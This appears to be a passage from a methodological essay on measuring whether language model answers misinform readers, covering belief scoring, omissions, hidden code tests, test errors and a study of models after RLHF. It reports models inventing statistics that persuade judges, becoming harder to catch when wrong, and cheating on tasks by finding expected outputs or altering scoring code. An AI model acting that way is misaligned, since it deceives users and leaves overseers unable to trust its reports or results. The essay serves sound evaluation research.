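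The scale makes all these scores hard to interpret. Before normalisation, misalignment in the house task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no net change. If a linear rescaling turned that range into 0 to 1, a conversation that changed nothing would score 0.67, and the average house score of 0.42 would mean that buyers usually ended up closer to the truth. When Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure as a penalty in further training, the house score fell from 0.49 for the ordinary instruct model to 0.11. They call this a 77.6% reduction, but a percentage means little unless the scale has a natural zero. An evaluator should report the raw change with its sign, and probably the total as well as the average per utterance. The average alone gives 0.5 to a speaker who misleads the listener about one fact over two utterances, but only 0.1 to a speaker who does the same over ten.

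### What silence does to a reader

Listing a fact makes it possible to measure its omission, but the result depends on how the reader interprets silence. In the formal model, the listener updates her beliefs only about facts that the speaker mentions, so her belief about an omitted fact stays at its prior, and the misalignment for that fact is zero.

Abdulhai and colleagues nevertheless present a charity conversation as a case where their measure successfully detects omissions. The worker talks about a planned kitchen in Kenya and leaves out that the charity has no passionate team and has not yet helped 100 children. The misalignment is 0.25, even though no utterance counts as deceptive. But according to the beliefs they print, the donor was wrong about both omitted facts throughout, so neither contributed to the score. The 0.25 arose because the donor came to believe that administrative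 costs were high, which the worker had not said, and stopped believing in the kitchen, which the worker had mentioned repeatedly. These changes look like noise in the model that guesses the beliefs.

Suppose the user in the backup example is a different reader, who assigns a probability of 0.5 to old logs being the cause and 0.4 to a restart being necessary, and treats the two as independent. She reads the answer that blames the logs and doesn't mention a restart, and her credence that the logs are the cause rises to 0.9. If she takes silence as no evidence, her credence that a restart is necessary stays at 0.4.

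But people who ask for instructions usually expect them to be complete. Suppose she thinks that an answer would mention a necessary restart 80% of the time, and would never mention an unnecessary one. By Bayes's rule,

P(restart needed | silence) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.12

The table compares these two readers with a third, who reads an answer that does mention the restart. The log score is for the true combination, and lower scores are better.

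| Reader | Old logs | Restart needed | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.32 |
| Takes silence as no evidence | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.47 |
| Takes silence to mean "no restart" | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.24 |
| Reads an answer that mentions it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The same true sentences can inform one reader and mislead another. Readers can also learn from what is left out. If a house buyer expects sellers to boast about a quiet neighbourhood whenever they can, she becomes more confident that a place is noisy when the seller doesn't mention noise.

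Philosophers disagree about whether leaving the first of these readers no better informed counts as deception. Fallis and Lewis hold that withholding information can mislead someone but doesn't always do so. If it merely keeps her from learning more, they would call it sneaky but not deceptive. They attribute a broader view to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, among others, on which preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough for deception.

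The two views use different baselines. Fallis and Lewis compare the reader with her earlier self, so the reader who infers nothing from the omission has not been misled. The broader view compares what she learned with what she could have learned. She ends 1.17 bits worse off than the reader who learned about the restart, so the omission counts as a loss even though the answer helped her overall. The broader baseline is usable only with a fixed list of facts, since every answer leaves out indefinitely many truths. For most evaluations, it seems best to keep the first comparison as the test of misinformation and report the second separately, as a measure of what the answer failed to provide.

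### Asking readers questions after the text

An evaluator can also give a reader the model's answer and then ask a question it should help with. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, started from quiz questions with known answers. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its topic, and a language model wrote the paragraph without seeing the original question. A reader then gave probabilities for possible answers to that question.

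Band and colleagues used this set-up to train a small model, Llama 2 7B, to state how confident it was. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. With both human and simulated readers, the resulting paragraphs led to better calibrated forecasts than those of models trained for factual accuracy alone, and the forecasts were about as accurate or more so. (A reader is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers she gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be right.)

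Good calibration over many questions doesn't show that a particular answer was harmless, because a well-calibrated reader who is 70% confident is still wrong three times in ten. It also doesn't show that the text was useful. Band and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it always gave its average accuracy as its confidence, but this wouldn't help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

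Their method also lacks a prior. They asked readers to ignore what they already knew, because they were interested in people who rely heavily on the model. An evaluator can therefore see what readers believe after reading the text, but not whether the text changed their beliefs. One remedy is to ask the same question of a second group who haven't read the text.

The log score also becomes infinite when a reader gives the right answer a probability of zero. Some readers did this, so Band and colleagues used the score for training but not for the final evaluation. An evaluator who wants to keep it can set a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01, the worst possible score is 6.64 bits.

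Several newer studies measure people before and after they read a model's text. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated statements that were known to be true or false, and the researchers measured how far each rating moved towards the truth (negative numbers) or away from it (positive numbers). The average was −0.35 for people who received a chatbot's personalised responses and −0.1 for a control group, so about 0.25 of the improvement is due to the chatbot. This measure is close to a human version of belief misalignment. Because the control group also improved, an evaluator shouldn't credit the text with the entire change.

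*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also recorded beliefs before and after an AI answer. In its fact-checking task, people's beliefs moved towards the ends of the scale, but the AI always supplied correct evidence, so the task doesn't test what happens when the AI is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 percentage points in manipulative dialogues. Like deceptive regret, that figure doesn't account for direction. A separate, more informative comparison showed that the odds of moving towards a harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive.

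Many evaluators simulate readers because human readers are expensive. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers asked 391 people for their opinions on three topics before and after they read three messages on each, then compared their changes of mind with simulated ones. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether weight-loss drugs are a good way to lose weight, so the result concerns how people change their minds, not whether they get closer to the truth. It still bears on belief misalignment. Abdulhai and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of deceptiveness, but that comparison doesn't establish that a human buyer would have believed what the simulated buyer did. An evaluator using simulated readers should ask some human readers the same questions and compare the credences.

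### Choosing the facts

Fixing the facts in advance means that somebody has to choose them. Shi and colleagues say that few benchmarks test omission because the designer has to specify what the model should have said. The choice is easiest when an independent document can supply the facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) uses the full article as the standard for testing whether a news preview misleads by omission. It keeps only stories whose previews need context to be properly understood, such as why the event happened or what will follow. A manual or a specialist's checklist could serve the same purpose for technical and medical questions.

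The evaluator can also get the facts wrong. In the nutrition task, Abdulhai and colleagues list "omitting all carbohydrates boosts energy" as false, but they treat it as true in one of their sample conversations. There, they describe the nutritionist's warning that giving up carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy as misleading. Someone other than the person who wrote the list should therefore check it.

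Choosing too narrow a list of facts can make a misleading speaker look honest. Abdulhai and colleagues imagine a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to infer wrongly that it has many bedrooms. An evaluator whose list includes only bathrooms will find that the buyer was informed, although adding bedrooms would show that she was misled. The researchers left such linked facts out of their tasks because human annotators would have found them hard to judge, but they are common in ordinary questions.

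A fixed list also misses falsehoods that don't bear on the question. In the backup example, a wrong default storage period would not affect the score, even if the user had to keep her logs for a set period. An evaluator who wants to catch such errors has to check the answer's claims as well, and should report that result separately because the claims checked differ from one answer to the next.

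## Judging by task success and hidden tests

An evaluator can also build a partition from what the reader will do. If two states of the world call for the same act, a reader who confuses them will still act correctly, so the evaluator can put both into one cell. When the answer is a computer program, the reader will use it, so the partition has one cell for states where the program does its job and another for states where it doesn't.

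### Grouping states by the best act

This way of drawing cells comes from work on why people ask questions. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) defines a decision problem as a person's probabilities, the acts open to her, and a number for how good each act would be in each state. Each act corresponds to the set of states in which no other act is strictly better. How much detail a person needs depends on the decision. Someone stepping off a plane knows where she is if she can say "Helsinki", but someone stepping out of a taxi needs to know more.

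Suppose a driver sees a warning light she doesn't recognise and asks a language model what it means. She can either drive on or stop and call a mechanic. The cause is a faulty sensor, but the model replies that the fuel cap is loose and that she can drive on.

| Cause | Payoff of driving on | Payoff of stopping | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fuel cap | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
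| Faulty sensor (true) | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Low oil | −90 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Overheating | −90 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If the evaluator treats the four causes separately, the answer is misinformation, because the driver's probability for the true cause falls from 0.3 to 0.04 and her log score worsens from 1.74 bits to 4.64. Driving on is best for the first two causes, and stopping is best for the other two. If the evaluator groups the causes by best action, the driver's probability for the true cell, "driving on is best", rises from 0.7 to 0.94, and her log score improves from 0.51 bits to 0.09.

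The answer also changes what she does. Before reading it, she expects driving on to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, so she would stop. Afterwards she expects 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 90 = 4, so she drives on and gains 10. A vaguer answer that raised her probability only to 0.85 would have moved her towards the truth without changing her decision, because driving on is worth the risk only if she is more than 90% sure. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to score her probability that an act is best or the result of the act she chooses, and the misinformation condition requires the probability.

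Van Rooy measures the value of an answer by how much it raises the expected payoff of the person's best act. Here that payoff rises from 0 to 4. An evaluator can't use this measure to detect deception, because it is calculated from the probabilities that the answer itself produced. If the oil had been low, the answer would still have had a value of 4, even though the driver would have lost 90 because of it.

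Grouping world states by best act doesn't always give a partition. In another of van Rooy's examples, someone wants an Italian newspaper and can walk to the station or to the palace. If both places sell one, both acts are best, so the cells "go to the station" and "go to the palace" overlap. The same happens with code, since many programs can do the same job. The evaluator can avoid the overlap by asking "Does this program work?" about one program at a time. That question has two exclusive answers, but which one is true depends on what the model wrote, as with "this answer is correct".

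States with the same best act can still differ in how bad a mistake is. Suppose driving on with low oil would ruin the engine, a loss of 500. Stopping is still best for both dangerous causes, but the driver can no longer judge from their combined probability whether the risk is worth taking. A stricter criterion avoids this problem. *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor 2014) studies signaling games in which an act can be partly right, and treats two states as the same if every act earns the same payoff in both, even if they differ in other ways. If a vervet monkey can escape leopards and human hunters by the same route, it needs only one category for them. In the car example, this criterion gives two cells with the original payoffs and three with the larger loss for low oil. The probabilities of these cells are always enough to calculate each act's expected payoff. *Games and Kinds*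 (O'Connor 2016) extends the argument to words, which help people act successfully and so need not pick out things with similar properties.

Martínez uses payoffs to measure the size of an error. The distortion of an act in a given state is

(best payoff − payoff received) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

where the best and worst payoffs are taken over the whole game. In Skyrms's abstract game with three states, the signal that the first two states share leads the receiver to an act that pays him 8 in either state, when he could have had 10. His distortion is 0.2 in those states and 0 in the third, an average of 0.13. Under Skyrms's rule, every use of the shared signal is misinformation, but the receiver never loses more than a fifth of what he could have had. As Martínez remarks, both Skyrms's rule and the accuracy rule ignore payoffs, although a receiver may care more about a distorted picture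 of the payoffs than about a distorted picture of the probabilities.

(An evaluator who wants to count only avoidable losses should compare each payoff with the best one available in the same state. By the formula above, stopping when the oil is low has a distortion of 0.1, even though the driver could not have done better.)

### A false explanation that leads to the right act

The driver now falsely believes that her fuel cap is loose. If the evaluator groups the causes by best act, this belief counts as harmless, because it led her to the right decision. Anyone who cares whether a model's answers are true may find that too generous.

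One reply is that the evaluator has described the decision too narrowly. The driver may buy a new fuel cap, or she may ignore the light next time because she thinks she knows what it means. If so, the decision problem should include these later choices, and the loose cap and the faulty sensor go into separate cells because they call for different repairs. Van Rooy cites David Blackwell's theorem that one partition is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when it is at least as fine. So whenever an evaluator merges two cells, the difference between them would have mattered for some possible decision. Merging them is acceptable if the evaluator knows what the reader is going to do. It is much riskier for an explanation that people will use in unforeseeable ways, such as a page in a textbook.

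The reply works less well when the sender wants to control what the reader does. In *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, Davis imagines a public health agency that advises people not to buy face masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. The advice might lead to the best overall result while giving people a false idea of how to avoid infection. Davis accepts that senders and receivers want different things from a signal, but still distinguishes maps that reflect the facts relevant to a decision from maps designed to control other people's decisions. A reader's comment on the essay objects that the agency would lose credibility and, with it, some influence over later events. An evaluator could account for that loss by extending the decision problem over several rounds, but the loss occurs only if people find out that the advice was misleading.

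Whether the reader acted correctly depends largely on whose payoffs the evaluator uses. Staying without a mask is the right act under the agency's payoffs, but under the payoffs of someone whom a mask would have protected, it is the wrong act, and the advice misled her about it. For a test of deception, the reader's payoffs seem the better choice. If the reader's act was right but the explanation was false, the evaluator should record the false explanation separately, because otherwise a model could score perfectly while inventing all of its reasons.

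### Writing tests and keeping them hidden

Code suits this approach because an evaluator can run it and see what happens. The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the task, including what the program receives, what it must return and how it should treat unusual inputs.
2. Write tests, each of which pairs an input with the required output.
3. Keep the tests from the model and from the people who will judge its programs.
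4. Run each program. Count it as a success only if it passes every test.
5. Ask each judge how likely the program is to pass, both before and after she reads it.

A task from *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what the first two steps involve. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any character that readers see as one, such as a family emoji that a computer stores as several codes. The project's maintainers had written 26 tests in ten categories. Some check that the function accepts negative positions, which count from the end of the text. The request doesn't mention negative positions, though it refers to a built-in function that accepts them. A programmer could leave them out and still do everything the request literally asked for. An evaluator should therefore compare each test with the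 specification and add any missing requirement to the specification.

The tests have to stay hidden because a model that has seen them can write a program that returns the expected outputs and does nothing else. Hiding the tests may not be enough if the solution is public. METR hid the tests from its agent, but in several runs the agent found the original human solution online, and METR excluded those runs from its analysis. Published benchmarks also leak gradually into training data. This was one reason OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

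The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a judge knows that half of a model's programs pass. She reads a program with a confident explanation, her probability that it will pass rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it fails. The answer has misinformed her. But if the evaluator had asked whether the code was good, the judge might have said no because the variable names were confusing, and the evaluator would have credited her with noticing a fault she had missed. The same mistake is possible in a study like that of Wen and others, in which people judge programs that hidden tests then grade.

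### Passing the tests, being correct and being usable

Three different events can count as success for a program:

- It passes these tests.
- It is correct, so it would do what the specification requires on every permitted input.
- It is usable, so the person who asked for it could put it to work without repairing it first.

In the 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, only four of which had passed. They judged that none of the 15 was ready to go into the project. Even among the four that passed, one lacked part of the core functionality, all had too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that repairing a submission that had passed would take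 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. (These estimates are rough, and the projects have unusually high standards.)

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. To measure how consistent such decisions are, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than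 by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not solving the reported problem. Only the last two reasons suggest that a program doesn't work. If a study of deception asked expert judges whether they would accept a program but used tests to establish the truth, a judge who knew the project's standards perfectly would seem to wrongly reject about half of the programs that passed.

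METR's models had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ in size for current systems. Whether a program is usable also depends on who will use it. A script that someone will run once and delete needs no documentation. An evaluator who chooses usability as the event has to specify the user and should expect some disagreement, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

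### How often tests give the wrong verdict

Tests can accept an incorrect program because none of them exposes its fault. They can also reject a correct program because they check for something the specification doesn't require.

The first kind of error was already well known in 2022, when Li, Choi and colleagues described a DeepMind system for programming contests in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They checked by hand one program that had passed the tests for each of 50 problems from several collections. The share of wrong programs was 30% in HumanEval and 60% in APPS, both existing collections, and 62% in their own raw data, which had about 12 tests per problem. They then generated more tests by altering existing inputs, and removed problems that still had too few. This brought the average to about 200 tests per problem and reduced the share of wrong programs to 4%.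 Many others were correct but too slow for the contest's limits, and counting these as errors raised the figure to 46%. The model had made up to a million attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that passed, so a single attempt would probably lead to fewer such errors.

The tests in newer benchmarks also miss some faulty code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. It found 36 problems with insufficient tests and 345 faulty code changes that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Correcting these records affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and changed 11 rankings.

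OpenAI's audits in 2026 drew attention to the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests with this flaw. This rate should not be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have overly strict tests.

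OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too and found that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in an open-source project to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other ways of solving the same problem. For example, a request might be for a form that refuses negative ages, but the test might also require the original programmer's exact error message, so a correct program with a different message would fail.

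METR's 2026 study seems more reassuring. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one problem. But with so few problems, the true share of such problems could plausibly be as high as 19%. METR also counted a rejection as mistaken only if a maintainer would have accepted the change, so it would not have counted the rejection of a program that worked but was badly written. OpenAI, by contrast, asked whether the tests for a problem could reject a correct solution, which is possible even if every solution they have rejected so far was wrong.

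These percentages also have different denominators. The AlphaCode figures are the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas a false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass. If a model writes 95 correct programs and five wrong ones, and all 100 pass the tests, 5% of the passing programs are wrong but the false positive rate is 100%.

### Correcting a deception measure for test errors

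Suppose a model writes 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs. The tests reject 10 of the correct programs and accept 20 of the incorrect ones. Human judges approve 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the incorrect ones, and their mistakes are independent of the tests'.

| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs | Approved by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 90 | 20 | 81 + 6 = 87 |
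| Fail the tests | 10 | 80 | 9 + 24 = 33 |

The judges' actual false positive rate is 30%. An evaluator who relies on the tests will find that the judges approved 33 of the 90 failing programs, or 37%. The rates differ because 10 of those 90 programs were correct, and the judges rightly approved most of them. The evaluator can accurately report that the judges approved 37% of the programs that failed these tests, but would be wrong to treat all of those programs as incorrect.

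For a single answer, a faulty test does the same harm as a wrong reference answer. If the test fails a correct program, the evaluator records misinformation when a judge rightly becomes more confident in that program.

The size of the distortion depends on how good the model is. Suppose a better model writes 180 correct programs and 20 incorrect ones, and the error rates of the tests and the judges stay the same. The tests now reject 18 correct programs and 16 incorrect ones. On average, the judges approve 16.2 of these correct programs and 4.8 of the incorrect ones, so the measured false positive rate is 21/34, or 62%. The judges are no easier to fool, but the model's programs seem far more misleading because correct programs now make up more than half of those that fail the tests.

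An evaluator can correct for this by carefully checking a sample of programs from each row of the table. Let w be the share of failing programs that are correct and v the share of passing programs that are incorrect. Let F be the judges' approval rate for failing programs and P their approval rate for passing ones. If the judges' mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes, the true false positive rate is

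((1 − v)F − wP) / (1 − v − w)

In the first example, w is 10/90, v is 20/110, F is 33/90 and P is 87/110, and the formula gives 30%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a subtle bug may escape both the tests and the judges. Suppose the judges still approve 30 of the 100 incorrect programs, but these include all 20 that the tests missed. They then approve 9 correct and 10 incorrect programs among the 90 that failed the tests, so the measured rate is 19/90, or 21%. This understates the true rate of 30%, and applying the formula would increase the error by lowering the estimate to 10%.

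A safer method doesn't assume independence. The evaluator sorts the programs into four groups, according to whether they passed the tests and whether the judges approved them, and checks a sample from each group. In the last example, a full check would find 20 incorrect programs among those that passed and were approved, 10 among those that failed and were approved, 70 among those that failed and were rejected, and none in the remaining group. The judges approved 30 of these 100 incorrect programs, which gives the true rate of 30%. With samples, the evaluator has to scale the number of incorrect programs found in each sample up to the size of its group, and the result is an estimate.

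### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can also pass the tests without doing the task, for example by finding the expected outputs or changing the code that calculates its score. An evaluator can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out. Suppose that in 100 runs, a model passes honestly in 40, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 40% if the evaluator counts it as failure, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out.

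The choice of how to class cheating runs can have a much larger effect on other measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours under another classification. METR does not consider these figures robust. The range is so wide because METR estimates the horizon from a curve of success rates against task length. Where that curve falls slowly, a small change in the success rate greatly changes the length at which it reaches 50%.

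For a measure of deception, the right class depends on what the evaluator asked the judge. Suppose a program contains a list of the tests' expected outputs, and a judge becomes more confident in it after reading the model's explanation. She moved towards the truth if the question was whether the program would pass the tests, but away from it if the question was whether the program does what the specification requires. The second question seems more relevant to most users, who want a program that works on their own inputs.

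METR reasonably excluded the runs in which its agent found the human solution online, because it wanted to know what the agent could do unaided. But in a study of deception, excluding such runs could remove the outputs that mislead people most. The evaluator should decide how to classify these runs before seeing the results, count them as failures if the question is about correctness, and report how many there were.

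### Advice that comes without tests

Most advice can't be run like a program. The outcome may come years later, and even then it may owe a lot to luck.

Suppose a patient with back pain asks a model which of two treatments to choose. The first helps 80% of patients like her, and the second helps 60%. If the evaluator judges each answer by what happened to the patient, a fifth of the recommendations for the better treatment will count as failures, and three fifths of those for the worse one will count as successes. A more suitable state is "the first treatment has the better chance of helping her". This is true or false when the model answers, and what happens to her afterwards doesn't change it. The evaluator needs clinical trials or similar evidence to determine whether it is true.

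If no such evidence exists, the evaluator can compare the outcomes of many people who received different advice. With about 80 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 60%, it would need more than 9,000 people in each group. Random assignment to the groups also matters, because people who seek different kinds of advice may differ in other ways.

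When the final outcome takes a long time to appear, an evaluator often has to use an early sign, such as a patient's pain after three months or the amount someone has saved after a year. The sign stands in for the final outcome roughly as tests stand in for correctness, and it can be wrong in both directions. The evaluator should use older cases where both the sign and the final outcome are known to estimate how often the sign is wrong.

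An expert panel is another substitute, and an evaluator can check it much as METR checked its maintainers, by mixing in advice whose quality is already known without telling the experts which advice that is. If the panel approves only 68% of the advice known to be good, its rejection of a model's advice is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

The reader's behaviour also adds uncertainty, since good advice can fail because she forgot a step. The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty, without waiting for the outcome, by asking her straight after she has read the answer what she intends to do. If her plan is already wrong, the cause is probably something she read or failed to find in the answer.

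## Choosing and reporting a partition in an RLHF study

A comparison of a model before and after RLHF needs one partition for both sets of answers. The evaluator can choose it in seven steps:

1. Name the receiver and the decision she has to make.
2. Write down the question that the decision depends on, without mentioning any model's answer.
3. List the mistakes that an answer could lead her into, and choose the coarsest partition that still separates the ones that matter to her.
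4. Check that someone can establish which cell is true, and that readers can give a credence in it both before and after reading an answer.
5. Record the partition, the scoring rule and any weights before looking at the outputs.
6. Choose a second partition, also in advance, as a check on the first.
7. Report both results, including how often they disagree.

Suppose the receiver is an administrator who must keep logs for 60 days by law. The system's default is 30 days, and she has to decide whether to change it. The partition needs only two cells, one for defaults of at least 60 days and one for shorter defaults. Answers of 90 days and 75 days mislead her equally, because either would lead her to leave the setting alone. An answer of 45 days is also wrong, but she would still change the setting, so this partition ignores the error. If she also had to buy disk space for the logs, the exact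 number would matter, and the evaluator would need finer cells. Without such a reason, finer cells add work for no benefit, and under Skyrms's rule they can also add verdicts of misinformation.

The easiest way to carry out the fourth step is to run a small pilot on questions outside the main sample. Two people independently establish the true cell for each question, and a few readers state their credences. If the two people often disagree, the evaluator should rewrite the question. For programs, a reader's prior credence is their estimate of how often this source's programs are correct.

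The table compares the options.

| Partition | What it registers | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer correctness | Whether the main answer is right | Invented evidence for a right answer (on a lenient reading), and how wrong a wrong answer is | A reference answer for each question and a rule for matching it |
| Claim-by-claim scoring | Which statements are false | Omissions, and false impressions that true statements create together | A check of every claim, and a test of the splitter |
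| Facts fixed in advance | Omissions and false beliefs about the listed facts | Errors about anything not on the list | An independent list of facts, and readers' credences in each |
| Task success | Whether acting on the answer works | False explanations that lead to the right act | Tests or outcome data, and a check of the tests themselves |

Claim-by-claim scoring takes many more checks than grading whole answers. Grading 250 answers as correct or incorrect takes 250 comparisons with a reference answer. If the answers average 35 claims, as ChatGPT's biographies did in the study by Min and others, claim-by-claim scoring takes 8,750 checks for each model. An evaluator who can't do that many for the main analysis can still use claim-by-claim scoring as the second partition on a random sample of answers.

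The second partition should catch errors that the first one misses. Strict and lenient versions of whole-answer correctness make a poor pair, because neither shows what an answer left out.

### A before-and-after experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after RLHF on two tasks. The models had already learned to imitate example answers before RLHF began. They were small and are now old, so the experiment is most useful here as a test of the procedure.

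The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model chose between one right and one wrong answer and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

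For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two rewards. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This roughly imitated the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

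People then judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students had 10 minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Each judge rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
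|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, gives the change as −1.8 points.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, because training might otherwise change which questions produce the errors. For each task, Wen and colleagues took 200 of the 250 questions from those where both models were right or both were wrong, and balanced the two kinds, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If the judgments are treated as independent, each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the true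 increase for APPS could be from about 5 to 32 points.

The restriction also affects the size of the result. Accepting a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting a right answer raises approval and lowers error by the same amount. So if half the answers are wrong both before and after training, the increase in the false positive rate over all wrong answers equals the sum of the increases in approval and error. The QuALITY models were right about half the time, so this calculation gives 9.4 + 7.4 = 16.8 points with the general reward, compared with 23.5 in the table, and 21.6 with the task-specific reward, compared with 24.1. An evaluator should report both versions, since the restricted rate excludes questions that only one of the models got wrong.

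### The QuALITY results under other partitions

The receiver in the QuALITY study is a hurried reader who has to decide which option is right. The state is well defined and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Because there are only two options, two models that get the same question wrong must have chosen the same option. Their judges therefore faced the same question with the same true cell. Wen and colleagues also assigned the questions at random, so most of the increase in false positives must come from the outputs themselves.

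Whole-answer correctness is a sensible choice for this receiver, but it doesn't score the arguments when the option is right. In one example, the model after RLHF supported a wrong option with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. If the option had been right, both the answer and the judge's approval would have counted as correct despite the invented statistics. Wen and colleagues found that both models tended to invent evidence and that judges were more convinced by the RLHF model's inventions, but they didn't count how often each model did so.

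Claim-by-claim scoring could therefore show that the arguments became less truthful after RLHF, or that they contained about as many false claims as before but presented them more persuasively. A program can do part of this check without new judges. When a model marks text as a quotation, the program can search the passage for those exact words and count the quotations that don't appear, separately for right and wrong options. This wouldn't catch a false paraphrase or a real quotation taken out of context.

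Testing readers on a list of facts fixed in advance would show whether they had formed false beliefs about the passage. Someone who chose the right option because of an invented quotation would do well on the original question but badly on a question about what the quoted character said.

### The APPS results under other partitions

Wen and colleagues show a pair of programs in which the one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the tests and the one written after RLHF passed 26.8%. Both count as wrong because each failed at least one test. A partition based on the share of tests passed would put the earlier program closer to success.

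The paper gives test results for four pairs of wrong programs, and the direction of the comparison differs between pairs, so the pair above can't be treated as an average.

| Pair | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 32.6% |

These are illustrations, so they don't show whether wrong programs generally got better or worse. An evaluator could find out by using the stored programs to calculate the average share of tests passed.

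A change in the receiver could even reverse the verdict. Suppose a user will run a program only on a few small inputs. The relevant state is then whether the program works on such inputs. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests their judges wrote, while wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. This user could be justified in having more confidence in the post-RLHF programs, even though they fail harder tests. The training reward was also much closer to her standard than to full correctness.

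The stricter partition still fits the experiment better, because the judges had to say whether the code was correct, and the full set of tests is a reasonable way to establish that, apart from errors in the tests. But the result then shows only that judges became worse at recognising programs that fail on some permitted input, which isn't the same as becoming worse at recognising programs that are useless to a particular person.

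Judging the programs by usability could give yet another result. The wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges found them harder to follow. If the correct programs changed in the same way, someone maintaining the code would find them less usable after RLHF even though they passed every test.

### Acceptance of wrong outputs and movement away from the truth

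Wen and colleagues recorded judges' confidence only after the judges had seen an output. Their results therefore show how often judges accepted wrong outputs, but not how much the outputs changed the judges' beliefs, which is what the misinformation condition requires.

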